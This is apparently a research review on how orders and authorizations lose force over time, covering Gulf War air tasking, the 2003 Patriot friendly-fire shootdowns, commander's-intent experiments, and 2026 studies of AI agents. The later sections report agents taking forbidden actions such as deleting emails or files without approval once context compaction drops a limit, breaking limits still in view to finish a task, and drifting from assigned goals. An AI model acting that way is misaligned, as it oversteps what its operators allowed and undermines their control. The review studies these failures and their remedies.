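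Crews complained about late changes. F-15E units wanted at least six hours' notice before take-off, and F-117 units reported that more than four changes to a mission became dangerous because crews had to rush their checks for enemy defences and other aircraft. Updating an order can therefore make it less safe if the people carrying it out have too little time to absorb the change. Planners solved one recurring problem, in which a late change upset a chain of others, by stationing tankers in set areas where aircraft could find them instead of matching each tanker to particular strike aircraft.

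In the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, planners used the same daily order against a much faster target. A launcher crew could set up, fire and leave in under an hour, so planners could not usefully specify a launcher's position in an order published the previous evening. Instead, they ordered aircraft to patrol likely areas. These orders stayed valid all night but rarely led to a launcher. The crews of two F-15Es on patrol once saw a missile take off but could not find the vehicle that had fired it.

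Even a last-minute order from a senior commander could rest on old information. Early in the 1991 Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded all US forces in the theatre, saw a radar image of an Iraqi convoy and demanded an attack. By the time his staff delivered the image to the air planners, it was several hours old, and nobody could tell them whether the convoy had moved. The crew of the surveillance aircraft that produced the image had already directed an attack on the convoy.

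### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, Greenwich time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The classification criteria and the rules on when a crew could fire in self-defence were fixed in advance. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

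The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how a friendly aircraft matched those rules. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them when it began its descent towards base, on a route chosen without regard to where the Patriots were. Its transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge with a code marking it as friendly, had probably lost power. The battery lacked the codes for a second, simpler system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

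The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's crew had instructions for flying without a working transponder, but they could follow them only if they knew it had failed, and they probably got no warning in the cockpit.

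Two days later another Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot hit a US Navy jet. The missile killed the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to the incident listing that accompanies The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), the system had misclassified the jet and somebody had approved the shot.

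Some conditions had changed since the rules were written, notably the broken transponder and the missing equipment. Yet the criteria would have matched a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder even a minute after they were approved, so the authorization was largely mistaken rather than lapsed. The case is also a reason not to rely on last-minute approval, because the person who decided to fire within a minute of the event had only the computer's classification and an unanswered challenge to go on.

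### Length of time or amount of change

| Case | Lead time | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafalgar | 12 days | Fleet sizes, wind, the enemy's course | Decisive victory |
| The Marne, order of 2 September | Hours to 3 days | First Army was already ahead; a new French army appeared | German retreat |
| Sinai | About 1 to 2 weeks | Positions of other brigades, Egyptian withdrawal | Victory, with a brigade left idle and friendly fire |
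| Gulf War, first two days | Plan up to 5 months old | Little | Almost no logged changes |
| Gulf War, later days | 11 to 35 hours | Weather, damage reports, moving targets | Changes to about 21% of sorties |
| Patriot | Rules undated; about a minute for the crew's decision | A transponder fault, missing codes and equipment | Two friendly aircraft destroyed, three people dead |

Lead time poorly explains why some orders worked and others failed. The two plans with the longest preparation, Nelson's and the opening script of the air war, worked well. Moltke's order was wrong within hours, and the crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had the shortest lead time of all.

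The amount of change explains these cases better, but still not well. It fits the contrast between fixed targets and Scud launchers, the most useful comparison here because the same planners used the same daily cycle for both. It doesn't fit Trafalgar, where Nelson had a third fewer ships than he had planned for and little else matched his memorandum exactly. Those changes mattered less because he had asked his captains to rely only on the enemy's leading ships being slow to return and on a British ship usually winning once it was alongside an enemy. Moltke's instruction depended on two armies being in a particular order on the road, and they weren't. Both cases agree with the failure-rate model, in which an order that depends on fewer premises lasts longer.

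A shorter lead time would still have helped in some cases. An order written an hour before take-off would have avoided many of the weather-related changes to missions on the fifth day of the air war, but it would not have helped the Patriot crew.

### What five chosen cases cannot show

This explanation is too easy to fit to a known outcome, because anyone can pick out the premise that failed and call it the important one. If the wind had died with Nelson's columns halfway to the enemy, historians might now cite the memorandum as a plan that depended foolishly on the weather. The British also had better gunnery and seamanship, which might have won the battle even with a worse plan.

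Lead times depend on the starting point chosen afterwards. For the retreat from the Marne, the lead time could be hours, weeks or months, depending on whether it is measured from the order of 2 September, an earlier directive in August, or the deployment plan the general staff had drawn up before the war.

These cases are also famous because something remarkable happened. Histories rarely record routine ones, such as a supply convoy whose orders were three days out of date and whose driver took another road. Such cases may be very common, and without them we cannot tell how often an old order does harm. The Patriot's rate of friendly fire also varies greatly with what is counted. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the two shootdowns at 18% of the system's engagements in the war, a rate it calls unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties in that campaign, so the system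 destroyed about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, although many of those never came near a Patriot. SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, judged the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" despite the deaths.

This problem affects the air tasking orders least, because the survey also counts the sorties that went ahead unchanged. But it doesn't show how many of those should have been changed, and nobody randomly assigned targets to long or short lead times. To separate the effect of an order's age from that of circumstances, researchers would have to give many officers the same order, change the situation for only some of them, and compare what they did with what their commander wanted.

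## Experiments on whether officers act as their commander intended

*Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) reports a study of commanders' intent. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army lieutenant colonel who taught at West Point, gave four battalion commanders a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. Each commander and his staff had a week to turn it into a battalion order with maps and a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. The battalion commanders knew that Shattuck was studying intent, but he told the company commanders only that they were practising writing orders.

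Shattuck read all the orders and wrote two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company could no longer carry out its assigned task but could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both cases the intent statement contained enough information to guide a decision. Shattuck asked the battalion commanders what they would expect each company commander to do. He then gave the same surprises to the company commanders, who reasoned aloud on camera. The battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their own.

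Sixteen officers each faced two surprises, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of their 32 responses (53%). Shattuck and Woods then discounted six of the 17. In three cases, the officer stayed in place, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because the officer had misread the information. In the other three, the officer chose a substantially different action, which the battalion commander accepted because the officer was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32 (34%).

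Discounting the coincidental matches makes sense if the aim is to predict what an officer will do next time. The officers who matched by coincidence fail the test that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Nozick, since nothing suggests they would have moved if the situation had called for it. All sixteen officers had given a backbrief, which gave each battalion commander a chance to correct misunderstandings, but the backbriefs covered the battle everyone expected.

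### Why officers chose differently

The officers who acted as their commander intended first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

The others generally didn't mention the intent. One ordered a move that the company didn't have time to finish, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few refused to act without more information. Some had reports on enemy units but left them out of their reasoning. Others kept to their assigned mission even though a major event nearby threatened the purpose of the whole operation. Shattuck also found officers who disagreed with their battalion commander about the meaning of standard terms such as "delay".

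Only some of these are failures to understand intent. The officer who misjudged the time may have known exactly what the commander wanted but been a poor tactician. The study also does not show that mentioning the intent caused better decisions, because more capable officers may both read orders more carefully and make better choices. Telling a subordinate to reread the intent might therefore help less than the pattern suggests.

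Woods had seen similar mistakes outside the army. He and two colleagues found that some nuclear plant operators kept following a procedure after circumstances had changed, while others departed from it without knowing enough to do so safely. In a separate study of technicians using a diagnostic computer system, the correct solution departed from the planned procedure in 78% of cases. Someone who delegates work should therefore expect departures from the plan and has to guard against both errors.

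The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the length of time made no visible difference. That is surprising given how much weight armies put on personal knowledge, but the study could easily have missed an effect. If the eight newest officers had matched on 4 of their 16 responses and the eight longest-serving on 7 of 16, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time, even if all the responses were independent.

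### How far to trust the 34%

Treating the 32 responses as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 52%. They weren't independent, though, because the eight responses from each battalion depended on the same order and the same judge. If the correlation between responses within a battalion were 0.2, the study would contain only as much information as

32 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) ≈ 13

independent responses, and the interval would widen to about 15% to 61%. The value of 0.2 is a guess, and four battalions are too few to estimate it well.

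The study also had no comparison group, such as officers from another battalion who had read the order but never heard the commander explain it. If those officers had matched the commander's answers 30% of the time, the briefings would have achieved almost nothing, whereas a rate of 5% would have meant they achieved a great deal. Asking the battalion commanders the same questions again a month later would also have helped, since subordinates can hardly match a commander whose own answers change.

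Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, raises a different objection in his chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a subordinate chose the same action, but several actions may fall within one intent. The three generous matches may have been acceptable, and counting them raises the result to 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 responses the commanders rejected might also have served their purpose. The 34% is best understood as how often officers arrived at their commander's own solution for the right reasons. The share who would have done something the commander could accept is unknown, but probably higher.

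The study provides even less evidence about lead time. Every officer had about the same time to prepare, so the mismatches can't show whether an intent becomes less reliable as it gets older. Every officer also faced a surprise, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement was there from the start.

### An intent written for a different battle

By the time subordinates need the intent statement, the situation the commander had in mind no longer exists. Shattuck and Woods describe this as communicating intent at "Time 1 and in Context A" for use at "Time 2 and in Context B". For example, an instruction to hold the enemy at a ridge may be meaningless if the commander expected them from the west and they arrived from the north.

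Shattuck and Woods, like Vego, want a statement of intent to describe the end state instead of the steps towards it, but the statements in the study often set out the method in great detail.

Shattuck describes a training exercise in California in which a brigade commander who took pride in his intent statements wrote a long one assigning tasks to each unit. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander answered, in some frustration, that if the battalion didn't get its job right, another unit would be unable to get through. Shattuck thought this answer stated his intent more clearly than the written version. The battalion commander now knew who depended on his result, and that knowledge would remain useful if the original method stopped working.

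The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. He found "anti-goals", meaning outcomes the commander does not want, in only 5 of 35 US Army statements. Stewart's chapter reports that Australian officers rated anti-goals the least important of eight features of an intent statement, and that no comparable category emerged when researchers asked 103 British military personnel what a statement should include. Officers may feel they can leave anti-goals unsaid because they share so much training. In the weekend clean-up, however, an administrator who followed the usual military pattern could leave out the most important sentence, the one saying not to lose files that somebody needs.

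*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) tested whether the wording of intent statements affects what people do, using a simulated law enforcement task. Some statements gave the values by which subordinates should set priorities, and others gave the commander's preference for particular actions. When missions changed unexpectedly, commanders and subordinates agreed more on which actions were best if the statement had given values. This experiment is better evidence about wording than Shattuck's study because it compared different statements, though it tested preferences in a simulation.

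Their measure of agreement was a rank correlation. The leader and the subordinate each rank the same possible actions, and the researcher compares the two lists. The most common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (n(n² - 1))

where n is the number of actions and d is the difference between the two ranks given to an action. Identical lists score 1 and reversed lists score -1. Suppose the clean-up agent finds a changed folder, and the administrator would rather it skipped the folder and phoned, then skipped it silently, then stopped all work, and only as a last resort deleted the folder. An agent that swaps the first two choices scores 0.8. So does an agent that keeps them in order but prefers deleting the folder to stopping work. The second agent is much more dangerous if the first two options are unavailable, so the correlation needs to be read alongside the cost of each error.

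In *Commander's intent and distributed collaborating teams*, Hayne, Troup and Li (2013) compared two intent statements in a computer game. Teams whose statement expressed the goal with authority did significantly better on measures of how they worked together. This is only indirect evidence that authoritative wording helps people do what the commander wants, because a team can work together well toward the wrong goal.

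### Later measurements

Other researchers replaced Shattuck's open question with questions that are easier to score. During an Australian Army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy gave a brigade commander and the commander's subordinates short descriptions of events and asked them to rank four possible reactions. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with the commander. So agreement among subordinates is poor evidence that they have understood an order. Agreement among copies of one AI model may be even weaker evidence, because the copies are likely to misread an order in the same way.

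Andrew Leggatt asked more than 100 people in a multinational headquarters exercise whether statements about their commander's intent were true or false. The commander helped write the statements and chose six for each of four days. Participants judged 70% of them correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The groups that worked most closely with the commander did better, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements, though they were no better at recognizing true ones. Stewart suggests that rejecting false statements depends on implicit knowledge, because commanders' orders focus on what the commanders want, and others have to infer what they don't want.

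Farrell (2004), in *Measuring Common Intent during Effects Based Planning*, studied the same exercise and also asked participants whether other groups' actions were consistent with the commander's intent. He rated shared intent in the headquarters between medium and low. Countries had different expectations of how closely a commander should be involved in planning, and the staff failed to produce the final order the exercise required. The true-or-false scores neither rose nor fell over the four days. Stewart reports that ratings of understanding and consistency generally improved in a later three-week exercise. Neither result suggests that understanding of intent fades over time. But participants were in regular contact with their commander and received new guidance, so the results don't apply to a person or agent left alone for a weekend.

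Better communications don't guarantee better understanding. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, used true-or-false statements in an exercise with soldiers from Singapore and the United States. One group had email, text chat and a shared drive, while a later group also had video conferencing, shared maps and other tools. The measure was sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) - z(share of false statements accepted)

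Here z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Someone who can't tell true from false scores zero. The group with basic tools averaged 1.35 and the better-equipped group 0.49. For a person equally ready to answer "true" or "false", these scores correspond to about 75% and 60% correct answers.

Thomas and colleagues can't attribute the whole gap to the equipment. Two-thirds of the first group had experience of peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 18% of those in the second group who answered the question. The commanders also led differently, and the first commander gave one officer the job of making sure everyone understood the intent. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, which is a more useful result. Leggatt similarly found that participants in countries where English isn't the main language made more mistakes but felt no less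 sure. A commander therefore learns little by asking subordinates whether they have understood.

Training may help. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) tested a pocket card with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Using the card, a leader describes a situation, asks "what if" questions, and discusses the subordinates' answers and their reasons. After 45 to 75 minutes of this, subordinates' answers to a questionnaire matched their leader's significantly better than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

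There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice or from spending an hour in conversation. Some teams consisted of officers on a course with a randomly chosen leader, and they may have had more to learn about each other than an established team would. Orvis and colleagues measured the gain immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether it would last until the next deployment. Still, discussing imaginary cases is a plausible remedy for what Shattuck found, because a "what if" question can raise in five minutes an important case that might never come up in months of working together.

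### Giving the same test to a person and an AI agent

An administrator could use Shattuck's method before trusting an agent with a weekend's work. The administrator writes the order and listens to the backbrief, and a colleague then writes the surprises. For each surprise, the administrator records the action they would prefer, any others they would accept, and any they would consider harmful. They must do this before seeing any responses, because a persuasive explanation may change their mind about what they wanted. The agent and a human assistant then receive the same order and face the same surprises. Someone who doesn't know who gave which response compares each one with the administrator's record. Recording a range of acceptable actions addresses Stewart's objection that Shattuck's commanders gave credit only for responses that matched their own choice.

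Shattuck's case of unexpected success is worth including. Suppose deleting twelve of the forty folders frees enough space for everyone. The agent could stop, because staff now have room to work, or continue, because the order was to delete the old test data in all forty. The administrator may not know which they want until somebody asks. If the person and the agent both choose wrongly, the order is probably unclear and the administrator should rewrite it. If only the agent chooses wrongly, the wording is less likely to be at fault.

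The test should also separate noticing a change from deciding what to do about it. Shattuck's officers learned what had happened from a report, but nobody would tell the clean-up agent that a colleague had moved customer records. In one version of the test, the colleague could put the records into a copy of the storage without telling the agent. In another, the agent would also receive a message that the records were there. If the agent deletes the folder only when it gets no message, it needs a better way of detecting changes. If it deletes the folder in both versions, it has a problem of judgment.

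To distinguish the effects of lead time and changed circumstances, the administrator would need four groups of tests. The percentages here are invented to show how to read the result:

| Acceptable responses | Early in the run | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 95% | 90% |
| A premise has failed | 70% | 40% |

In this example, a long run alone lowers the rate by 5 percentage points and a changed premise alone lowers it by 25. A changed premise late in a long run lowers it by 55, much more than the sum of the two separate effects. A study that tested only late surprises, as Shattuck's in effect did, would find the 40% rate but could not separate the effects of the run's length, the changed premise and their combination. The same table works for people, with a week in place of 600 steps. A further version could pause the agent for two days between steps to separate the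 effect of elapsed time from that of the length of its record.

Detecting such differences takes many responses. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 50% from one of 70%, a researcher needs about 93 independent responses in each group, almost three times as many as Shattuck collected in total. Collecting that many from officers is expensive, and officers remember a surprise once they have seen it, whereas an agent can start each run with no memory of the last. But running one surprise a hundred times mostly measures how consistently the agent handles that surprise, so the colleague still has to write many different ones. People who use the storage every day are likely to think of changes that the administrator would not, though the tests still can't include surprises that nobody has imagined.

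## Experiments on whether AI agents keep to limits set at the start of a run

An agent can break a limit even if nobody touches the storage all weekend and every premise of the authorization still holds. By Sunday, Friday's instruction to ask before touching the finance department's files may be one line among thousands in the agent's record, with little influence on its next step, or compaction may have removed it. The agent may also still have the instruction but delete a finance folder without asking, because that frees up the most space.

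### Removing the limit on purpose

In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent built simulated workplaces in which an agent had a legitimate job and a limit on how to do it. In one, the agent had to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software update, but was not allowed to carry it out without the release owner's approval. The researchers separately varied whether the job was urgent, whether the limit was still in the agent's text, and whether the agent had a working tool for the forbidden action. To remove the limit, they replaced the agent's record with a summary that kept the goal and progress but left the limit out. They counted a violation only when the forbidden action took effect in the simulation.

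The first 1,200 runs covered five models and six kinds of work:

| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limit still in the text | 0% violations | 9% |
| Limit missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the definition, since an agent can't complete an action the environment doesn't offer. Urgency affected violations less than the missing limit did. When the limit was missing and the action available, urgency raised violations from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models broke the limit slightly less often.

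Ying and colleagues then tried ten more kinds of work. In each, the job was urgent, the limit was missing and the agent was able to take the forbidden action. The agents broke the limit in 62% of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30% to 92% across models. Across kinds of work, it ranged from 20% for granting privileged access to 100% for undoing the update. It was 28% for permanently deleting old records, the job closest to the weekend clean-up. When the researchers repeated all 250 runs with the limit left in place, the agents never broke it.

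A last comparison tested whether summarizing was itself harmful. Summaries that kept the limits led to no violations in 100 runs, while those that omitted them led to violations in 87% of runs. The 87% figure is higher than the 62% because it comes from the four kinds of work with the highest violation rates.

These results show how much an agent depends on having the limit in the text it reads, but not how often the limit is lost during a long run, because the researchers removed it themselves. The runs were also short. In the software example, the agents with and without the limit began to act differently at the third step. The summary in that example also mentioned that a direct way to undo the update was available, so an agent without the limit had some reason to think it should go ahead.

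### Letting a model write the summary

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) let the models choose what to keep when the record was compacted. In each test, an agent received a rule, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. When the whole record was visible, none of the seven models broke a rule in 189 runs. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule did what it forbade in 47% of runs.

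Three AI judges checked whether 81 of the summaries still contained the rule. A majority found it in 18, and none of the agents that received those summaries broke the rule. Of the 63 agents whose summaries lacked the rule, 40% broke it. Chen also tested GLM-5.1 with a long, unsummarized record, and it kept to the rules every time. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back reduced the rate to zero.

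The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of the rules when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Each combination had only 15 runs, so these rates are rough, but the gap is large. An administrator who tests an agent with one compaction method therefore can't assume it will behave the same way with another.

Compaction most affected rules specific to one organization, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or on purchases above $100, raising violations by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of widely shared norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Developers train models to respect those norms, so an agent can follow them without a reminder in its text. A model would not learn from training that it must ask before accessing the finance department's files.

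Chen compared four ways of shortening the record. The violation rate was 38% when the agent kept only its most recent exchanges, 36% with summaries of summaries, 26% with an ordinary summary, and zero when the agent kept the beginning and end of the record. The last method worked because the rule was at the beginning, so it might not protect a limit that the administrator added halfway through. Violations rose with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. However, Chen deliberately required very short summaries, and the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23% when the maximum length was cut from 300 words to 15.

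### How often summaries lose limits

To estimate the risk in ordinary use, one needs to know both how often summaries lose limits and what agents do afterwards. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured both in a simulated inbox. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails in 30. The limit had survived in only 25 summaries, and just 2 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among those. The overall violation rate is

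V = L × a + (1 - L) × b

where L is the share of summaries that lose the limit, a is the violation rate without it and b is the rate with it. Here L is 75%, a is 28 out of 75, or 37%, and b is 2 out of 25, or 8%, which together give the 30%.

L varies enormously between studies. Wang and colleagues also inserted limits into long records and checked whether various summarizing methods, mostly using smaller models, preserved the limits. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on a task with three rules against cheating, then examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents.

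| What the summary had to preserve | Share lost |
|---|---|
| Limits inserted into long records (Wang and colleagues) | 83% |
| Limits already present in coding tasks (Wang and colleagues) | At least 71% |
| Rules against cheating, first summary (Salle and colleagues) | About 31% |
| Users' requirements in real coding sessions (Salle and colleagues) | 19% |

One reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues often added limits to records pieced together from separate conversations, where a limit had little to do with the text around it. Results also depend on the model. In the cheating test, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 of the three rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although the models were told to include constraints that should persist.

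The average number of missing rules in that test rose from 0.9 in the first summary to 1.9 in the tenth. If each summary had independently dropped the same share of the surviving rules, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. A rule that survived the first few summaries therefore had a better chance of surviving the next. Knowing which model writes the summaries may be more useful than knowing how many summaries there have been.

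Combining two studies gives a rough estimate for the clean-up. In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. If an agent breaks a lost limit 62% of the time, as in Ying's ten kinds of work, and never breaks one it still has, it would break about 23% of limits overall. This estimate is too rough to be a forecast, since the models differed and Ying's agents always had a forbidden action available.

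Newer models still lose information when the record of a run is compacted. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs in which an agent had succeeded, compacted the record partway through and tested whether an agent could still finish. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, finished correctly 68.5% of the time, and the average was 56.7%. But these figures measure completed work, and an agent can finish its work after losing a limit. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, two of the models scored about the same however often they compacted. If a company checks on Monday only that the folders are gone, it would not notice that the agent had lost the finance rule on Saturday.

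### Prohibitions and required actions

In the real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' descriptions of what to build, but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone and 36% of those about how to work. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and an agent can continue without remembering a prohibition. An agent can also recover part of a forgotten description from the files it has already written, but the finance rule leaves no such trace in the storage.

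Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reported a similar difference when the original rules stayed in the record. Agents in a simulated debugging session read eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions, and had to write a long report after 5 to 25 turns of conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number every time. Gemma 4 31B showed almost no decline, with two violations in 363 runs, and Gamage could not establish why.

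The results for individual rules, which Gamage recorded for only four of the twelve models, support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. The steady decline came mainly from the bullet-point rule in two of the four, plus a ban on code blocks in Mistral. All four models followed the other three prohibitions in at least 87% of their reports. Models sometimes omitted required actions too. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing marker in more than half of its reports, even at turn 5.

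Some requirements might also last because the agent can copy its own earlier replies. An agent that writes the incident number in every reply keeps adding examples to its record, whereas avoiding bullet points leaves nothing to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of a growing record.

If copying does help, the administrator could build the finance rule into the task by requiring the agent to record which department owns each folder before deleting it. Each entry would remind the agent of the distinction, and a person could check it later. Nobody has tested this here, and an agent might habitually write "not finance" without looking.

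### Breaking a limit that is still in view

Agents sometimes break a limit even when it is still in the text they are given. In the first set of runs by Ying and colleagues, this happened 28 times. The published totals imply that all 28 violations came from one kind of task, in which the agent had to recover a missing file using only the team's own resources and report that it was stuck if the permitted methods ran out. Three of the five models broke the limit in 28 of their 30 runs, while the other two always kept to it. Some models seem much less likely to keep to a limit when doing so means failing at the task.

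*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a simulated robot arm controlled by an agent that wrote its own programs. The instructions forbade touching an obstacle. Using GPT-6 Astra, the agent recognized the obstacle and repeated the limit in its reasoning, but avoided a collision in only about 34% of attempts. Xu and colleagues conclude that it treated the limit as less important than the task. Lack of skill probably contributed too, because the tools they later added for planning a route around the obstacle also raised task success from 50% to 81%.

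*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) focuses on agents that understand a limit but break it to do better on a performance target. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), which reviews research of this kind, reports that many leading models break limits under pressure to meet a target and that newer generations are not reliably safer. Administrators therefore have reason to say what should happen if the goal and the limit conflict, as in the clean-up order, which put keeping files ahead of finishing the job.

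### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. For example, they instructed an agent to maximize profits while showing it news articles and emails from its colleagues that argued for reducing emissions. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum) by comparing the agent's investments with those it made without such pressure. All four models drifted to some degree. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated the profit goal. Adding that profit was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly, and the best agent then kept almost entirely to that goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

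Newer models mostly resist this kind of pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation for 30 steps with models up to GPT-5.1, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted more than trivially. But when the researchers gave newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several did not return to the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently did so across these tests. A company could create the same situation by switching to a better model partway through a run and letting it continue from the old model's record.

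An agent can also stick to a goal for too long. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Revising the instructions partway through a run may therefore not be enough to change what the agent does.

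Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a series of twelve tasks and placed comments in the code with arguments against their instructions. GPT-5 mini was told to skip a repeated security check for speed. With comments in favour of doing the check, it was disobeying in all ten runs by the ninth task. It seldom drifted from security towards speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely disobeyed in either direction in this test, but drifted towards privacy in another.

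It is debatable whether all of this should count as failure. Some of the comments claimed that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law. In a real company, such a notice might be the first sign that an assumption behind the authorization no longer held, and a good agent would stop and ask. The researchers could count every departure as drift because they knew the notice was false. A low drift score may therefore mean that an agent sensibly kept to its authorization or that it ignored new information. The review of military testing also finds no accepted criterion for telling drift from reasonable adaptation.

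Newer models thus still show goal drift, but less often under simple pressure. The evidence lags behind the models, since GPT-5.1 is considerably older than GPT-6 Astra. The runs are also short compared with a weekend's work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which runs exceeded 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs that collapsed, and the collapses were not clearly connected to the agent's context window filling up. So keeping the record short may not prevent every failure in a long run. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, considers two proposed remedies: splitting a long goal into smaller ones and having agents periodically reassess their course. It found no benchmark in the literature it cites that tests whether either preserves a goal over hours or days.

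All these experiments measure the length of a run in steps, turns or tokens, not hours. Those are probably the right units for studying how agents lose track of instructions, since the text in an agent's context doesn't change while it waits.

### Keeping limits in force

The simplest remedy is to repeat the limit. In the inbox experiment, restating it in the first message after compaction reduced the share of sessions with deletions from 30% to 13%. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, but calculated these intervals from the decline in compliance with the bullet-point rule and did not test whether repetition stops it. Because the administrator is asleep for most of the weekend, the harness would have to repeat the limit. Stronger wording helps less. In one of the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, calling a limit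 important raised the share of summaries that kept it from 24% to 38%.

A harness can preserve limits more reliably if it stores them outside the record. Wang and colleagues used a second, small model to read each of the user's messages, copy any limits into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the limits, compared with 1% to 12% for ordinary summaries. The agents then chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time, though this test gave them only two options. Chen attached the rules word for word after each compaction, which added only about 47 tokens, and recorded no violations in 189 runs. Agents with the attached rules also completed 99% of similar but permitted requests, so the reminder didn't make them refuse legitimate work.

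Storing limits separately works only for limits that someone has stated. The list must also show which limits have been withdrawn, or the agent might keep asking about the finance files after the administrator has told it to stop.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check the summary that replaces an agent's full record. The agent continues with the full record for a few steps while another model writes the summary. A judge then compares the summary with what the agent did next and corrects it if it lacks something the agent relied on. This raised accuracy on coding and web-browsing tasks by up to 8.8 percentage points. The check catches most errors of that kind because they usually show up within three steps. But if the summary loses a rule about a finance folder and the agent doesn't reach that folder for another three hundred steps, its actions before then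 may not reveal the loss.

Software can also enforce a limit whether or not the agent remembers it. Xu and colleagues kept the obstacle's position outside the agent's record and had a separate program reject any planned route that crossed it. This check and tools for choosing how to grasp objects together raised collision avoidance from about 34% to 92%, though some of the gain came from better planning. Collisions still occurred, and such a check can fail when its information about the world is inaccurate.

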